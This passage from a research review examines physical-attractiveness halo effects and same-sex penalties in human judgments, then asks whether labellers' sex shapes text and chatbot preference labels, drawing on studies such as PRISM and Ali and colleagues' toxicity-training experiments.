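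Montoya argues that attractive people have a stricter standard for who counts as attractive, so they give others less of the credit that goes with good looks. The students' ratings of the targets' looks partly accounted for the effect, which supports this explanation. The better-looking students marked everyone down, and pairwise labels remove this kind of difference in leniency. The effect was also small, with students one standard deviation above the average in looks scoring targets about 0.28 points lower on sociability than students one standard deviation below it. The experiment included no faces of the rater's own sex, so it doesn't test the penalty that Agthe and colleagues found.

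In Study 3 of the 2011 paper, students filled in a standard self-esteem questionnaire, and the researchers estimated the three-way interaction at different scores. The interaction's standardised size was 0.39 for students one standard deviation below the average, 0.19 at the average, and practically zero at one standard deviation above it. Agthe and colleagues concluded that people with high self-esteem don't need to belittle an attractive rival.

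This is thin evidence for such a specific claim. The experiment had 127 students in eight conditions, about 16 in each, and the difference by self-esteem had to pass only the 5% threshold. The students answered the self-esteem questions last, after studying the photograph. If attractive people of one's own sex lower one's self-esteem, as the researchers theorize, the scores may be partly a result of the photograph. Montoya found that self-esteem made no difference to ratings, but he used only faces of the opposite sex, which shouldn't be threatening under the researchers' theory.

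Self-esteem is also a poor substitute for a measure of the rater's looks. Among Montoya's students, self-esteem had a correlation of 0.10 with a panel's ratings of their looks, and even the students' ratings of their own looks had a correlation of only 0.17 with the panel's. Asking labellers how attractive they are would therefore be a poor way to predict how a panel would rate them.

### Rivalry and other explanations

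Agthe and colleagues explain both halves of their pattern by what the rater stands to gain or lose. Raters would like to meet an attractive person of the opposite sex. They would rather keep away an attractive person of their own sex, who invites an unflattering comparison and may be a rival for partners. On this account, people should make biased choices because they imagine future contact with the applicant.

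To test this, the researchers asked the students in Studies 1 and 2 how much they would like to work with the applicant and become friends. Controlling for these answers reduced the standardised size of the three-way interaction from 0.25 to 0.11 in Study 1 and from 0.38 to 0.19 in Study 2. The wish for contact therefore accounts statistically for about half of the effect.

That doesn't show that the wish came first. In Study 1 the students made their hiring recommendation before they answered the questions about contact, and someone who has just marked an applicant down is unlikely to say they are eager to work with that applicant. Wanting to work with an applicant is also close in meaning to wanting to hire them, so the two answers would correlate under almost any explanation.

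Earlier experiments that Agthe, Spörrle and Försterling summarise provide better support. The bias vanished when the targets were children, who are neither partners nor rivals. Homosexual men gave attractive men more credit for their success and attractive women less, as the female students did. Competition for male partners would produce that result, whereas a dislike of being outshone by people of one's own sex would not. So the rater's sex is partly a proxy for sexual orientation, and "same-sex penalty" describes the average rater in a mostly heterosexual sample.

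Rivalry should also weaken when raters don't regard the target as part of their own dating pool. In *On the Borders of Harmful and Helpful Beauty Biases*, Agthe, Strobel and colleagues (2016) used ethnicity to test this, because people more often date within their own ethnic group. They again measured credit for ability minus credit for luck rather than open ratings, which people may censor.

The first of their two studies tested whether the pattern exists outside white European samples. In it, 583 international students in Germany, from Latin America, Asia and the Middle East, each judged a person of their own ethnic group. The three-way interaction appeared in every group. Women gave attractive women significantly less credit than plain women, with average scores of 0.63 and 2.50. Men gave attractive men 0.92 and plain men 1.52, but this difference was not significant. Men from the Middle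 East scored the attractive man higher, by 2.26 to 0.80, but this difference was not significant either.

In the second study, 2,557 white German students judged targets from one of five ethnic groups.

| White German raters | Plain white target | Attractive white target |
|---|---|---|
| Men judging men | 1.67 | −0.23 |
| Women judging women | 1.69 | −0.01 |
| Men judging women | 0.59 | 1.08 |
| Women judging men | 1.12 | 1.36 |

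For white targets, the drops in the first two rows were significant and the rises in the last two were not. This is the reverse of the hiring study, where the preference for attractive people of the opposite sex was the larger effect. For African, Asian, Latin American and Middle Eastern targets, the three-way interaction was absent (F = 0.37), although the raters could tell which faces were attractive. A direct test confirmed that the pattern differed between white targets and the other targets.

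The photographs probably don't explain the difference, because the second study reused the Latin American, Asian and Middle Eastern pictures that had produced the bias in raters of the same ethnicity in the first. The measure matters more. When the researchers instead asked the German students about their wish for contact, a similar interaction did appear for Latin American targets, though it was weaker than for white ones. Only white Germans judged people of other ethnicities, so it's unknown whether the bias narrows in the same way for other raters. A correction for a panel's balance of men and women that was worked out on one set of targets may therefore be wrong for another.

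Other researchers explain penalties for good looks by workplace competition rather than romance. In experiments described in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, raters who expected to compete with a candidate preferred the unattractive man because they thought him less capable and therefore easier to beat, so the halo itself caused the penalty. A woman's looks had no significant effect. Workplace competition could explain why men marked down attractive men in Agthe's studies, but not why women marked down attractive women.

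*Perceived Entitlement Causes Discrimination against Attractive Job Candidates* proposes another cause, that employers reject attractive candidates for relatively undesirable jobs because they suspect them of feeling entitled to something better. This explanation doesn't apply to Study 1, because editor at a well-known magazine is a desirable job. But it suggests that some penalties for attractive applicants don't depend on the rater's sex.

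It is easy to read rivalry into the results of one field experiment. In *Are Good-Looking People More Employable?*, Ruffle and Shtudiner (2015) answered 2,656 real job advertisements with pairs of nearly identical CVs, one with a photograph and one without. HR Magazine's *In recruitment beauty is not in the eye of the beholder* gives the response rates for men as 20% with an attractive photograph, 14% with none and 9% with a plain one. Women did best with no photograph, and were 22% more likely to get a response than women with a plain photograph and 30% more likely than women with an attractive one.

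The researchers later surveyed the people who screened applications at 25 of the companies. According to a press release about the study, *Are good-looking people more employable?* (2010), 24 of them were women, their average age was 29, and most were single. In the release, Ruffle named female jealousy as a primary reason for the result. Attractive women fared worst when the company recruited for itself, with half the response rate of other women. Live Science's *Attractive Women May Be Less Likely to Get Hired* reports that they did no worse than plain women when an employment agency did the screening. This difference is the detail that best fits the jealousy explanation, because agency staff would not have to work alongside the person they picked.

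But almost none of the screeners were men, so there was no male group to compare the female screeners with. Jealousy of good looks also cannot explain why plain women, too, did worse with a photograph than without one. Attaching a photograph seems to have counted against women in general, and in the overall figures attractive women did only slightly worse than plain women.

If rivalry explains the same-sex penalty, there is little reason to expect that penalty in preference labels for plain text, because a chatbot's reply is neither a possible partner nor a competitor for one. This prediction is untested.

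Under the rivalry account, the raters' age also matters. The raters in Agthe's experiments were students, mostly in their early to mid-twenties, and the hiring and admissions studies showed them targets of about their own age. Agthe and colleagues acknowledge that raters much older or younger than the target might see neither an opportunity nor a threat. Such raters should show a smaller penalty, and perhaps a weaker preference for the opposite sex, but samples of young people judging other young people could not test that.

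## Online studies of faces since 2024

In most of the hiring and admissions experiments, young students judged a handful of faces, so one unusual photograph could distort a result. Recruiting online makes it practical to use far more raters and faces. The largest recent study is also designed to address a more basic problem, that two people who differ in looks usually differ in other ways too.

### The same people with and without a beauty filter

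Gulati, Martínez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *What is beautiful is still good*, recruited 2,748 adults aged 18 to 88, half of them women. Most were white and lived in Britain or the United States. The photographs came from two research collections and showed 462 people with neutral expressions, half of them women. The people shown included 50 from each of six ethnic groups and 162 white people who were young, middle-aged or old.

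The researchers put every photograph through the beauty filter of a popular selfie app, which alters the skin, eyes, nose, chin, cheekbones and lips. Each rater then saw photographs of ten different people, five of them filtered. The researchers did not tell the raters about the filter. The raters scored each person's attractiveness, intelligence, trustworthiness, sociability and happiness from 1 to 7, going by gut feeling. Each picture received at least 25 ratings, and the researchers took the median.

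The filtered and original pictures show the same person in the same pose and clothes, so if raters find the filtered version cleverer, they can't be responding to a real difference in ability. Talamas and colleagues had already found signs that looks mislead raters. Judgments of students' faces predicted the students' grades better once the researchers statistically removed the influence of attractiveness.

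The filter changed more than attractiveness. It made women look about seven years younger and men about five, and it made women look more feminine. Gulati and colleagues think the change in apparent age matters little, because apparent age explained very little of the variation in the other ratings.

Filtering raised the median attractiveness score for 96% of the people and lowered it for none. The average rose from 3.57 to 5.01, and the scores for the other four traits also rose. In the table, the slope is the number of extra points a person received for each extra point of attractiveness. The last column is calculated from the researchers' fitted lines and the two attractiveness averages.

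| Trait | Slope before filtering | Slope after filtering | Variation explained before | Variation explained after | Rise in average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.30 | 0.12 | 33% | 4% | 0.46 |
| Trustworthiness | 0.20 | 0.17 | 18% | 7% | 0.30 |
| Sociability | 0.39 | 0.38 | 36% | 32% | 0.73 |
| Happiness | 0.39 | 0.35 | 26% | 19% | 0.75 |

Gulati and colleagues found the attractiveness halo in a large and varied sample. It was strongest for social traits, as Feingold and Eagly had found. Unlike them, Gulati and colleagues also found a modest halo for a trait close to honesty.

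### Where the halo levels off

The slope relating attractiveness to perceived intelligence fell by more than half after filtering. Gulati and colleagues attribute this to saturation: beyond a certain level, further attractiveness adds little to how intelligent someone seems. About 75% of the filtered faces scored 5 or more for attractiveness, compared with 17% of the originals, so most filtered faces would be past that level.

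The original photographs show the same pattern. According to an appendix to *What is Beautiful is Still Good*, the slope for intelligence was 77% lower among the more attractive half of the ratings than among the less attractive half. The slopes for the other three traits were 60% to 68% lower, so saturation is partial. Among the 79 people who already scored at least 5 for attractiveness without the filter, filtering raised attractiveness further but didn't significantly raise scores for intelligence or trustworthiness. That test is weaker than it looks, because the group was small and attractive people gained less from the filter.

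Saturation may not be the whole explanation. If the slope falls from 0.30 to 0.12, averaging 0.21, while average attractiveness rises by 1.44 points, perceived intelligence should rise by roughly 0.21 × 1.44, or 0.30 points, but it rose by 0.46. The filter may therefore have made people seem more intelligent in some other way, perhaps by making their skin look healthier.

Saturation could explain why some experiments found no halo. Gulati and colleagues give the example of a 1980 study by Timmerman and Hewitt, which compared two *Cosmopolitan* models before and after professional make-up. The make-up made the women more attractive but didn't change how intelligent they seemed, perhaps because both were already very good-looking. Saturation means that the shared bias *c* in the earlier formula shrinks as attractiveness rises. Looks would then affect a choice between a plain person and an average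 one more than a choice between two attractive people. None of the slopes in the table is negative, so the halo levels off without becoming a penalty.

### Men's and women's ratings of the faces

The rater's sex explained almost none of the variation in any of the ratings. The person's attractiveness explained 14% to 16% of the variation in individual ratings of the four traits before filtering and 7% to 11% after filtering.

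A few differences between male and female raters passed the researchers' strict significance threshold (p < .001). With the original photographs, women rated female faces as more attractive than men did, and men rated them as more sociable than women did. Men and women did not differ in how they scored male faces.

Only after filtering did men rate the male faces as less attractive, and the female faces as less trustworthy, than women did. The difference in sociability disappeared. Under a same-sex penalty, women rather than men would have given the beautified women lower scores. Men's lower attractiveness scores for filtered men fit a penalty better, but men didn't score those faces significantly lower than women did on intelligence, trustworthiness, sociability or happiness.

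Despite its size, the study did not directly test whether the halo is stronger in men. The statistical model allowed men and women to score male and female faces differently, but it left out *b*, the interaction between the rater's sex and the target's looks. It therefore treated an extra point of attractiveness as having the same effect on both sexes' ratings. The researchers have published their data, so others could estimate *b*.

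The study also didn't settle whether raters' own looks affect their judgments. Raters scored their own attractiveness, and these scores had no significant correlation with the attractiveness scores they gave others. The researchers then left self-rated looks out of the analysis, so they didn't test whether good-looking raters show a weaker halo effect. Self-ratings would have been a poor measure of looks anyway, since they hardly matched a panel's ratings in Montoya's experiment.

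*Beauty and the Bias* (2025) used the same 462 people to test models that judge faces. *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* (2026) reports that models' attractiveness ratings agreed slightly better with women's ratings than with men's.

Raters of both sexes gave women's faces higher attractiveness scores than men's, but lower intelligence scores after statistical adjustment for attractiveness. Before the adjustment, the median intelligence scores for men and women were about the same. Women were more attractive on average, so the halo effect should have given them higher intelligence scores than men. For example, if each extra point of attractiveness predicts 0.30 more points of intelligence, a woman who scores one point higher than a man for attractiveness but the same for intelligence is 0.30 points below the intelligence score her looks would predict.

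Filtering widened this gap by 331% among male raters and 159% among female raters. These percentages are large partly because the starting gaps were small. Gulati and colleagues also write that men found women less intelligent after filtering than before. That claim is doubtful, because they rescaled the two sets of ratings separately and warn against comparing them directly. They also asked raters to judge each person relative to others of the same race and gender, which makes any comparison between men's and women's scores harder to interpret.

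### Choosing a doctor from a photograph

In *Influence of Physical Attractiveness and Gender on Patient Preferences* (Wei, Yu and Li, 2024), participants in China imagined needing a doctor, whereas Gulati's raters had nothing to decide. The 282 participants in the first experiment imagined having stomach pain while travelling at night. Each saw one doctor's name, title, department and photograph on a consultation website. The AI-generated face was male or female and either moderately or highly attractive.

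When the doctor and participant were of different sexes, the average competence score was 4.95 out of 7 for the moderately attractive doctor and 5.45 for the highly attractive one. When they were of the same sex, the scores were 5.21 and 5.09. The interaction between the doctor's attractiveness and whether the sexes matched was significant (P = .015). Participants' willingness to choose the doctor followed the same pattern, which was statistically accounted for by perceived competence but not by friendliness or expected embarrassment.

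When rater and doctor were of the same sex, the drop from 5.21 to 5.09 was far from significant (P = .52), with a 95% interval from about −0.47 to +0.23. Agthe and colleagues' hiring study found a drop of 0.64 points on a ten-point scale when women judged women, or about 0.43 on a seven-point scale. The doctor experiment can't quite rule out a penalty of that size, and it can't rule out a small halo either. It does support the claim that good looks help less when rater and doctor are of the same sex.

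With equal numbers of same-sex and opposite-sex raters, attractiveness would add about 0.19 points to a doctor's score, though the overall effect was not significant. Even the less attractive doctors scored above the middle of the attractiveness scale, so the halo effect may have been small because it had already levelled off. The study also used only four faces, and its analysis combined men judging men with women judging women, so a halo effect among raters of one sex could hide a penalty among raters of the other.

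The second experiment is closer to preference labelling. Wei and colleagues showed 158 people in Shenzhen photographs of three women doctors and asked them to choose one. In a third experiment, 150 other people chose from the same photographs, shown with nearly identical descriptions of each doctor's training and experience.

| Raters | Most attractive doctor | Middle doctor | Least attractive doctor |
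|---|---|---|---|
| Men, photographs only | 60% | 31% | 9% |
| Women, photographs only | 37% | 60% | 3% |
| Men, with qualifications | 39% | 47% | 15% |
| Women, with qualifications | 44% | 47% | 9% |

When shown only photographs, men favoured the most attractive doctor and women the middle one, a significant difference (P < .001). Only two of the 78 women favoured the least attractive doctor, which suggests that women were not simply penalising looks. They may have penalised only the most attractive doctor, or something else about the middle doctor's photograph may have appealed to them. Because all the doctors were women, the result could also reflect men caring more about looks regardless of the doctor's sex.

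In Wei and colleagues' study, men picked the most attractive doctor more often than women did, by 24 percentage points when the pain was severe and by 20 when it was mild. These similar gaps hardly support the paper's conclusion that men and women differ only when the illness is serious. Wei and colleagues base that conclusion on the difference being significant for severe pain (P = .008) but not for mild pain (P = .09).

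The effect of adding information about the doctors' qualifications is more convincing. Without it, men chose the most attractive doctor more often than women did, by 23 percentage points. With it, they chose her less often than women did, by 5 points. The 95% interval for this 28-point change runs from about 6 to 50 points, although the two experiments used separate samples. Looks still seem to have mattered, because only 18 of the 150 participants chose the least attractive doctor, though her qualifications were about as good as the others'.

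### Looks, liking and moral character

A halo might arise because raters infer good qualities directly from a face, or because they like attractive people and think well of anyone they like. Bocian, Szekely-Copîndean and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating the beautiful is moral stereotype*, tried to separate these explanations. They preregistered their hypotheses and ran three experiments, with final samples of 788 Americans, 1,913 Poles and 1,094 Britons.

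In the first two experiments, each participant judged a man and a woman who were either both moderately or both highly attractive. Participants said how much they liked each person, then scored how ethical, principled, honest and trustworthy the person seemed. Highly attractive women scored higher for moral character than moderately attractive women (4.56 versus 4.16 in the United States, and 4.34 versus 3.85 in Poland). The differences for men were in the same direction but smaller and not significant.

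Liking strongly predicted the moral ratings, and attractiveness no longer predicted them significantly once the researchers controlled for liking. This fits the idea that attractiveness affects moral ratings through liking but can't prove it, since people may also like someone because they think the person is honest.

The third experiment therefore varied liking and looks separately. Participants answered 17 questions about their preferences, such as whether they preferred reality shows or sitcoms. They then saw a woman whose answers, supposedly from another participant, matched or contradicted 14 of theirs. Similar answers raised her average liking score from 5.32 to 6.10 and her moral score from 4.69 to 5.00. Participants liked the highly attractive woman no more than the moderately attractive one, and rated her as less moral (4.73 against 4.96) and more vain (3.80 against 3.15).

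The reversal shows that attractiveness does not always improve judgments of moral character, but its cause is unclear. The study used only one woman at each level of attractiveness, and participants rated even the "moderately" attractive one 5.07 out of 7 for looks. Gulati's results suggest that extra attractiveness adds little to perceived trustworthiness at that level, so it could lower the moral rating by making a woman seem vain. Bocian and colleagues suggest other reasons, including cultural differences and the way the task drew attention to similarity.

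The rater's sex is again missing from the part of the analysis relevant to this report, because Bocian and colleagues included it only as a control for leniency. They could have tested for a same-sex penalty in their third experiment, since all its participants judged a woman.

### Cases of academic malpractice

Makin, Taylor and Macpherson (2025), in *Perceptions of Academic Malpractice are not Always Biased by Halo Effects*, found no halo effect when raters judged a detailed case. In their first study, 302 psychology undergraduates at the University of Liverpool read about a student whose essay had 50% similarity with a published article, unattributed quotations and a misleading word count. The text came with a photograph of the accused student, who was either attractive or unattractive and always of the opposite sex to the rater. Raters scored from 1 to 10 how likely it was that the student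 knew the behaviour was wrong, how severe the penalty should be and how serious the offence was.

The two groups differed by 2.1 standard deviations in how attractive they found the accused, but by no more than 0.05 in any of the three judgments. The data were 7 to 8 times as likely if there was no halo effect as if there was one (a ratio called the Bayes factor). With this many raters, an effect larger than about 0.28 standard deviations is unlikely, but a smaller one remains possible.

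Only 28 of the raters were men, too few to show whether male raters have a halo effect that female raters lack. Every rater judged someone of the opposite sex, so the study couldn't detect a same-sex penalty. But Agthe and Wei found that good looks helped most in opposite-sex pairings, which makes the absence of a halo effect here more surprising.

The second study gave 42 academic psychologists a case about a researcher who kept changing an analysis until it produced a significant result. Looks had no significant effect on their judgments either. With 21 raters in each condition, however, the study could have missed even a moderately large halo effect.

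Makin and colleagues suggest that people may now be more aware of their biases and correct for them. A simpler explanation is that guilt and blame have more to do with integrity than with ability, and the older reviews found almost no halo for integrity. The result therefore doesn't conflict with the halo Gulati and colleagues found for intelligence.

The information raters have may also matter. Gulati's raters had only a face and instructions to go with their gut, while Makin's had a specific account of what the accused had done. In the doctor experiments, adding qualifications to the same photographs made men's and women's choices more alike. But Landy and Sigall's essay experiment showed that information doesn't always remove the halo.

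Makin's raters also gave their scores on a screen that no longer showed the photograph or the case. The researchers think a strong halo effect would have lasted until then, but they didn't test this, so the study can't separate the effect of having a detailed case from the effect of no longer seeing the face.

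## Rater sex in labels of text and of model outputs

In the experiments so far, raters usually saw a face, while most labellers see only text. Men and women may still respond differently to a text's tone, its subject or the people it mentions. A rater's leniency cancels out when they compare two texts, so a difference between men's and women's absolute scores is only weak evidence that they would choose differently.

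### Scores for ordinary text

Long before chatbots became popular, researchers trained language programs on texts that people had labelled, for instance by marking how positive a sentence was. In *Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender Across NLP Tasks* (2022), Biester, Sharma and colleagues compared men's and women's labels in four such datasets, all of which used absolute scores. They chose these four largely because they could find out the raters' sex. They had contacted the researchers behind 23 dataset papers, and most of the 16 who replied had not collected demographic details.

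| Task | Men | Women | Items | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions in news headlines | 3 | 3 | 1,000 | 0.28 to 0.61 |
| How similar two words are | 196 | 157 | 498 | 0.053 |
| How related two words are | 196 | 157 | 498 | 0.79 |
| How positive a text about age is | 736 | 744 | 14,071 | 0.021 |
| How certain a writer is of a claim | 282 | 211 | 1,200 | 0.76 |

To get the *p*-values, the researchers measured how much the men's scores differed from the women's. They then randomly shuffled the raters between the two groups up to 10,000 times and counted how often the shuffled groups differed more than the real ones. The values in the table include a correction for running 11 tests, seven of them on the headlines.

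Men's and women's ratings differed significantly only on how positive a text was. Men more often chose "somewhat positive" or "somewhat negative", while women more often chose neutral or one of the extremes. The two sexes seem to use the scale differently, which needn't change which of two texts they find more positive.

The headline ratings could hardly have produced a significant result. Six people can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even if sex has no effect, the split by sex has a one in ten chance of showing the largest difference. The word-similarity result just missed significance. That dataset included words that men and women associate differently, so a difference was likely to appear there.

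Biester and colleagues also tested whether raters agreed more with others of their own sex. If men and women disagree about which texts deserve high scores, women's scores should be closer to the typical score among women than among men. None of these comparisons was significant. This second test is more relevant to preference labels, because disagreement about which texts deserve high scores would also affect pairwise choices.

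The researchers warn against extending their results to every task. Earlier studies that did find differences mostly dealt with hate speech and other abuse, which may be aimed at a group the rater belongs to.

### Fairness judgments on pairs of comments

For *Whose Preferences?* (2024), Lerner, Dorner and colleagues showed raters pairs of online comments, many of them toxic, that had much the same meaning but mentioned different groups, such as two religions. Raters said whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete one comment and leave the other. If not, they could say that deleting the first was more justifiable, that deleting the second was more justifiable, or that either could be deleted without the other. The researchers chose 1,500 pairs on which earlier raters had disagreed, and 1,000 people each judged 20 of them.

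The rater's sex made almost no difference. Men's odds of accepting unequal treatment were 1.01 times women's (*P* = .8). The 95% interval is about 0.95 to 1.07 if we treat the roughly 20,000 judgments as independent, but the true interval is somewhat wider because each person made 20 judgments.

Other traits mattered more. The odds were 0.85 times as high for people aged 38 or over as for younger people, 0.81 times as high for political independents as for Democrats, and 0.79 times as high for people with only a high school education as for those with a bachelor's degree. An odds ratio of 0.79 would turn a rate of 40% into about 35%.

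The raters compared two comments, but they judged whether the two deserved equal treatment, which isn't a preference label. Lerner and colleagues combined the three answers that allowed unequal treatment into one category, so their analysis doesn't show which comment a rater found more justifiable to delete. If men tended to find it more justifiable to delete insults about men, and women insults about women, both groups could still accept unequal treatment equally often, and the analysis would show no difference. The result is good evidence that men and women are about equally willing to treat such comments differently, but it doesn't show whether they would delete the same one.

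### Scores for model replies

Men and women did rate model outputs differently in one study. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each participant read five replies that a chatbot without safety filtering gave to prompts about gender, and rated on five-point scales how much they agreed that each reply was toxic, stereotyped, helpful, sensitive and emotionally aware.

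Men rated the replies as 18% less toxic and 20.9% less stereotyped than women did, after adjustment for age, country, politics and ethnicity. Sex made no significant difference to the other three ratings, including helpfulness. For comparison, Black participants rated the replies as 58% more sensitive than White participants did.

These percentages come from a statistical model for ordered ratings, so they probably describe the odds of giving a higher rating. If so, when 50% of women agreed that a reply was toxic, about 45% of men would. The differences between the sexes would be about 0.11 standard deviations for toxicity and 0.13 for stereotyping, both small compared with the halo effect of 0.31 that Feingold found for intelligence.

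The results don't show that men and women would prefer different replies, since men may score every reply slightly lower. There may be an interaction between the rater's sex and the subject of gender, but it can't be detected in this study because all the prompts were about gender. In the earlier formula, when *x* is the same for every target, the term *b t x* adds a constant for each sex, which is indistinguishable from leniency. Separating the interaction from leniency would require neutral prompts as well.

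Raters of the same sex also disagreed a good deal. For toxicity, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.38 among women and 0.38 among men, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and about 0 is agreement no better than chance. A rater's sex therefore does little to predict how that person will score a particular reply.

The PRISM dataset covers a much wider range of raters and topics. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples of about 300 each meant to represent the populations of Britain and the United States. In late 2023, participants filled in a survey about themselves and then held up to six conversations with language models. Two could be about anything, two were about something important to the participant, and two were about something controversial.

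In each conversation, up to four of 21 models answered the participant's first message. The participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without displaying the number. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model, which gave two replies at each turn for the participant to score. Researchers can turn these absolute scores into pairwise choices by checking which of two replies the same person scored higher.

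PRISM could help show how much of the variation in scores is associated with the rater's sex and how much with topic, country or the individual rater. Kirk and colleagues don't give this breakdown in their main results, and they leave separating participant, model and conversation effects to future work. The dataset is public, so other researchers could attempt it.

Participants in PRISM wrote their own prompts, so a reply normally has only one rater, and researchers can't compare a man's score with a woman's for the same text. They can compare how men and women score the same model, but men and women may have asked it different things. Women and non-binary people discussed gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did. If a model handles those issues badly, women's scores for it will be lower than men's even if men and women have identical tastes.

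The reported results suggest that country, topic and individual taste all matter. The researchers converted the scores into pairwise wins to rank the models. One of the Llama models fell seven places among raters in Asia, and a Mistral model rose seven places among raters in Africa. Zephyr, a small open model, did well in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones. Results from random samples of 100 people varied so much that the ten best models were almost level. People with different backgrounds preferred different replies even when they asked nearly the same question.

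One experiment with the data tested the effect of the panel's sex alone. The researchers repeatedly drew panels of 100 people from the American sample, found the model each panel scored highest on average, and measured how well that model suited the whole sample. Panels of men did worse than mixed panels. For any target level of average satisfaction, the models chosen by mixed panels were at least as likely to reach it.

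This is the closest PRISM comes to showing that a panel's sex ratio matters, but the evidence is limited. If half of the 300 Americans were men, each male panel included about two thirds of the same 150 men, so the result may depend on those particular men's tastes. The experiment also used panels to choose a finished model, which is a much coarser decision than training a reward model on thousands of labels. No panel could have satisfied everyone, because participants chose even the most popular model at most 45% of the time when they saw it alongside three others.

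### Choices between model replies

The largest of these datasets with direct pairwise choices leaves out sex. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in Britain and the United States talk to two anonymous models at once and say which was better overall, with ties allowed. They set recruitment quotas for age, ethnicity and politics, and left gender for future work.

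Their statistical model estimates a general skill for each of 28 chatbots, then adjusts it for each group of raters. These adjustments are rater-by-target interactions of the kind that pairwise comparison does not cancel out. A chatbot's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. For example, one Mistral model ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 or over. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

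Some changes in rank are bound to happen by chance, because many of the lower-ranked models were too close to tell apart. Participants also chose their own topics, so older and younger people may have tested the models on different things. Still, the figures show why comparisons of men's and women's labels have to account for age. If the women on a panel are older than the men, a difference due to age could look like a difference due to sex.

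Another way to test whether raters' traits matter is to tell a model about them and see whether people like its replies better. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited PRISM's participants back two years later, and 530 people from 52 countries each compared four models without knowing which was which.

The generic model was a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained a second model on the pooled PRISM preferences. They trained a third on the same preferences but added a component that learned each participant's tastes. The fourth received a written profile of the participant in its instructions. The profile gave demographic details such as age, gender and employment status, and for some participants it also summarised their past preferences.

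| Model | Chosen after first reply | Later score compared with generic model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on individual preferences | 31.8% | +5.78 |
| Trained on pooled preferences | 28.5% | +4.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 0 |
| Given a written profile | 17.7% | −3.61 |

The first column of figures shows choices among four replies, so random choice would give each model 25%. The second shows absolute scores out of 100 that raters gave after a longer conversation. The models rank in the same order in both columns.

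Demographic details therefore did not help the model write replies that people preferred. The average score was 52 when the profile contained only these details and 59 when it included the summary of preferences, although Kirk and colleagues call the differences between the types of profile minimal. Models with a profile also wrote shorter replies, averaging 262 characters at the first turn, compared with 306 for the generic model. After adjustment for length, participants no longer chose the models with a profile significantly less often than the generic model.

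This test doesn't settle whether sex predicts preferences. The profile combined several traits, so the test can't isolate the effect of gender. The result also depended on how well the model could use a profile to improve its reply. Given the profile of a 40-year-old woman, a model may follow a stereotype, even if women's tastes differ slightly from men's in some other way. The researchers used fairly small models and note that larger ones would probably make better use of a profile.

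Comparing the two trained models gives a better idea of how much personalization could help. The model trained on individual preferences had an advantage of 0.113 in log-odds over the one trained on pooled preferences, which under the Bradley-Terry formula means that people choosing between just those two would pick it 53% of the time. If learning from a person's own past choices adds so little, knowing only that person's sex would probably add less, at least with this method.

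Reply length had a much clearer effect, with each additional 100 characters in a first reply multiplying its odds of being chosen by 1.57. This effect may be partly a preference for more information and partly a shared bias.

### From the raters to the trained model

A small difference between men's and women's labels matters more if training passes it on to the model. Ali and colleagues tested this in seven language models by training separate versions of each on women's and men's toxicity ratings, with equal numbers of ratings from each sex. An automated judge scored the models' replies. Models trained on women's ratings were less toxic than those trained on men's, with a pooled difference of 0.035 (*p* = .002). Training on everyone's ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242 compared with no such training, about seven times the difference between training on women's and men's ratings.

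The researchers used Direct Preference Optimization, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected replies, so they had to convert the five-point scores into such pairs. If the two scores in a pair came from different raters, differences in those raters' leniency could explain part of the effect. The result shows that raters' sex can affect a trained model, but it doesn't by itself show why.

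The effect did not extend to emotional awareness, which did not differ significantly between models trained on women's toxicity ratings and those trained on men's (*p* = .86).

Lerner and colleagues got a less clear result when they trained classifiers to predict fairness judgments. They trained on raters' guesses about what the average American would say, because they had too few of the raters' own opinions. The table gives balanced accuracy, which averages a classifier's accuracy on the two possible answers, so random guessing scores 50%.

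| Training labels | Tested on women's labels | Tested on men's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Women's | 62.0% | 60.7% |
| Men's | 62.7% | 59.8% |

The classifiers scored slightly lower on labels from the sex they were trained on than on labels from the other sex, but the differences are within the margin of error. This gives no evidence that they learned tastes specific to each sex, which should have made them do best on labels from the sex they were trained on. In another test, the two sets of classifiers differed in accuracy on a mixed set of labels (*P* < .05), so the source of the labels had some effect, but it is hard to interpret.

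The sexes might be expected to disagree about toxicity and fairness. It would be more surprising if labels on neutral conversations carried a group's traits into a model. A small experiment with PRISM data tested this for the rater's country instead of sex. The experimenters used only unguided conversations and selected about 600 pairs of replies from each country's raters, in the United States, Britain, Chile and Mexico. Each pair consisted of a participant's highest-scored and lowest-scored replies. They then trained four copies of a very small model (half a billion parameters), one on each country's pairs.

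The experimenters first looked for differences in style between the American and British copies. Three of the 22 features they measured in replies to neutral prompts differed reliably. The American copy used more colons and a slightly more varied vocabulary, and the British copy used more question marks. All three differences were under 0.3 standard deviations, and about one of the 22 features would have differed by chance. A classifier that used these features to guess which copy had written a reply was right 52.7% of the time, only slightly better than chance.

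They also gave the copies questions from international opinion surveys and compared their answers with those of people in the four countries. If the models had picked up their raters' national outlook, each copy should have matched its own country best, but none reliably did. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the advantage for a copy's own country ranged from −0.033 for Chile to +0.022 for the United States, and every interval included zero.

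This is weak evidence against such transfer, because the experiment was unlikely to detect it. The model was tiny, there were few pairs, and the two scores in a pair could differ by as little as two points out of 100. Larger models trained on more labels might pick up patterns this one missed. The small differences in style are equally uncertain, since raters in the two countries had written different prompts and two training runs can differ by chance.

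The same method could test whether raters' sex affects models trained on their labels. Researchers would have men and women label the same neutral pairs, then train one group of models on the men's labels and another on the women's. They would also split the raters into random halves and train models on each half's labels. A difference between the men's and women's models would be evidence of an effect only if it were larger than the difference between the random halves' models.

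### The missing measurement of labellers' looks

None of these researchers reported how attractive their raters were. PRISM's survey covers age, gender, employment, marital status, education, ethnicity, religion, English proficiency and country, but not appearance.

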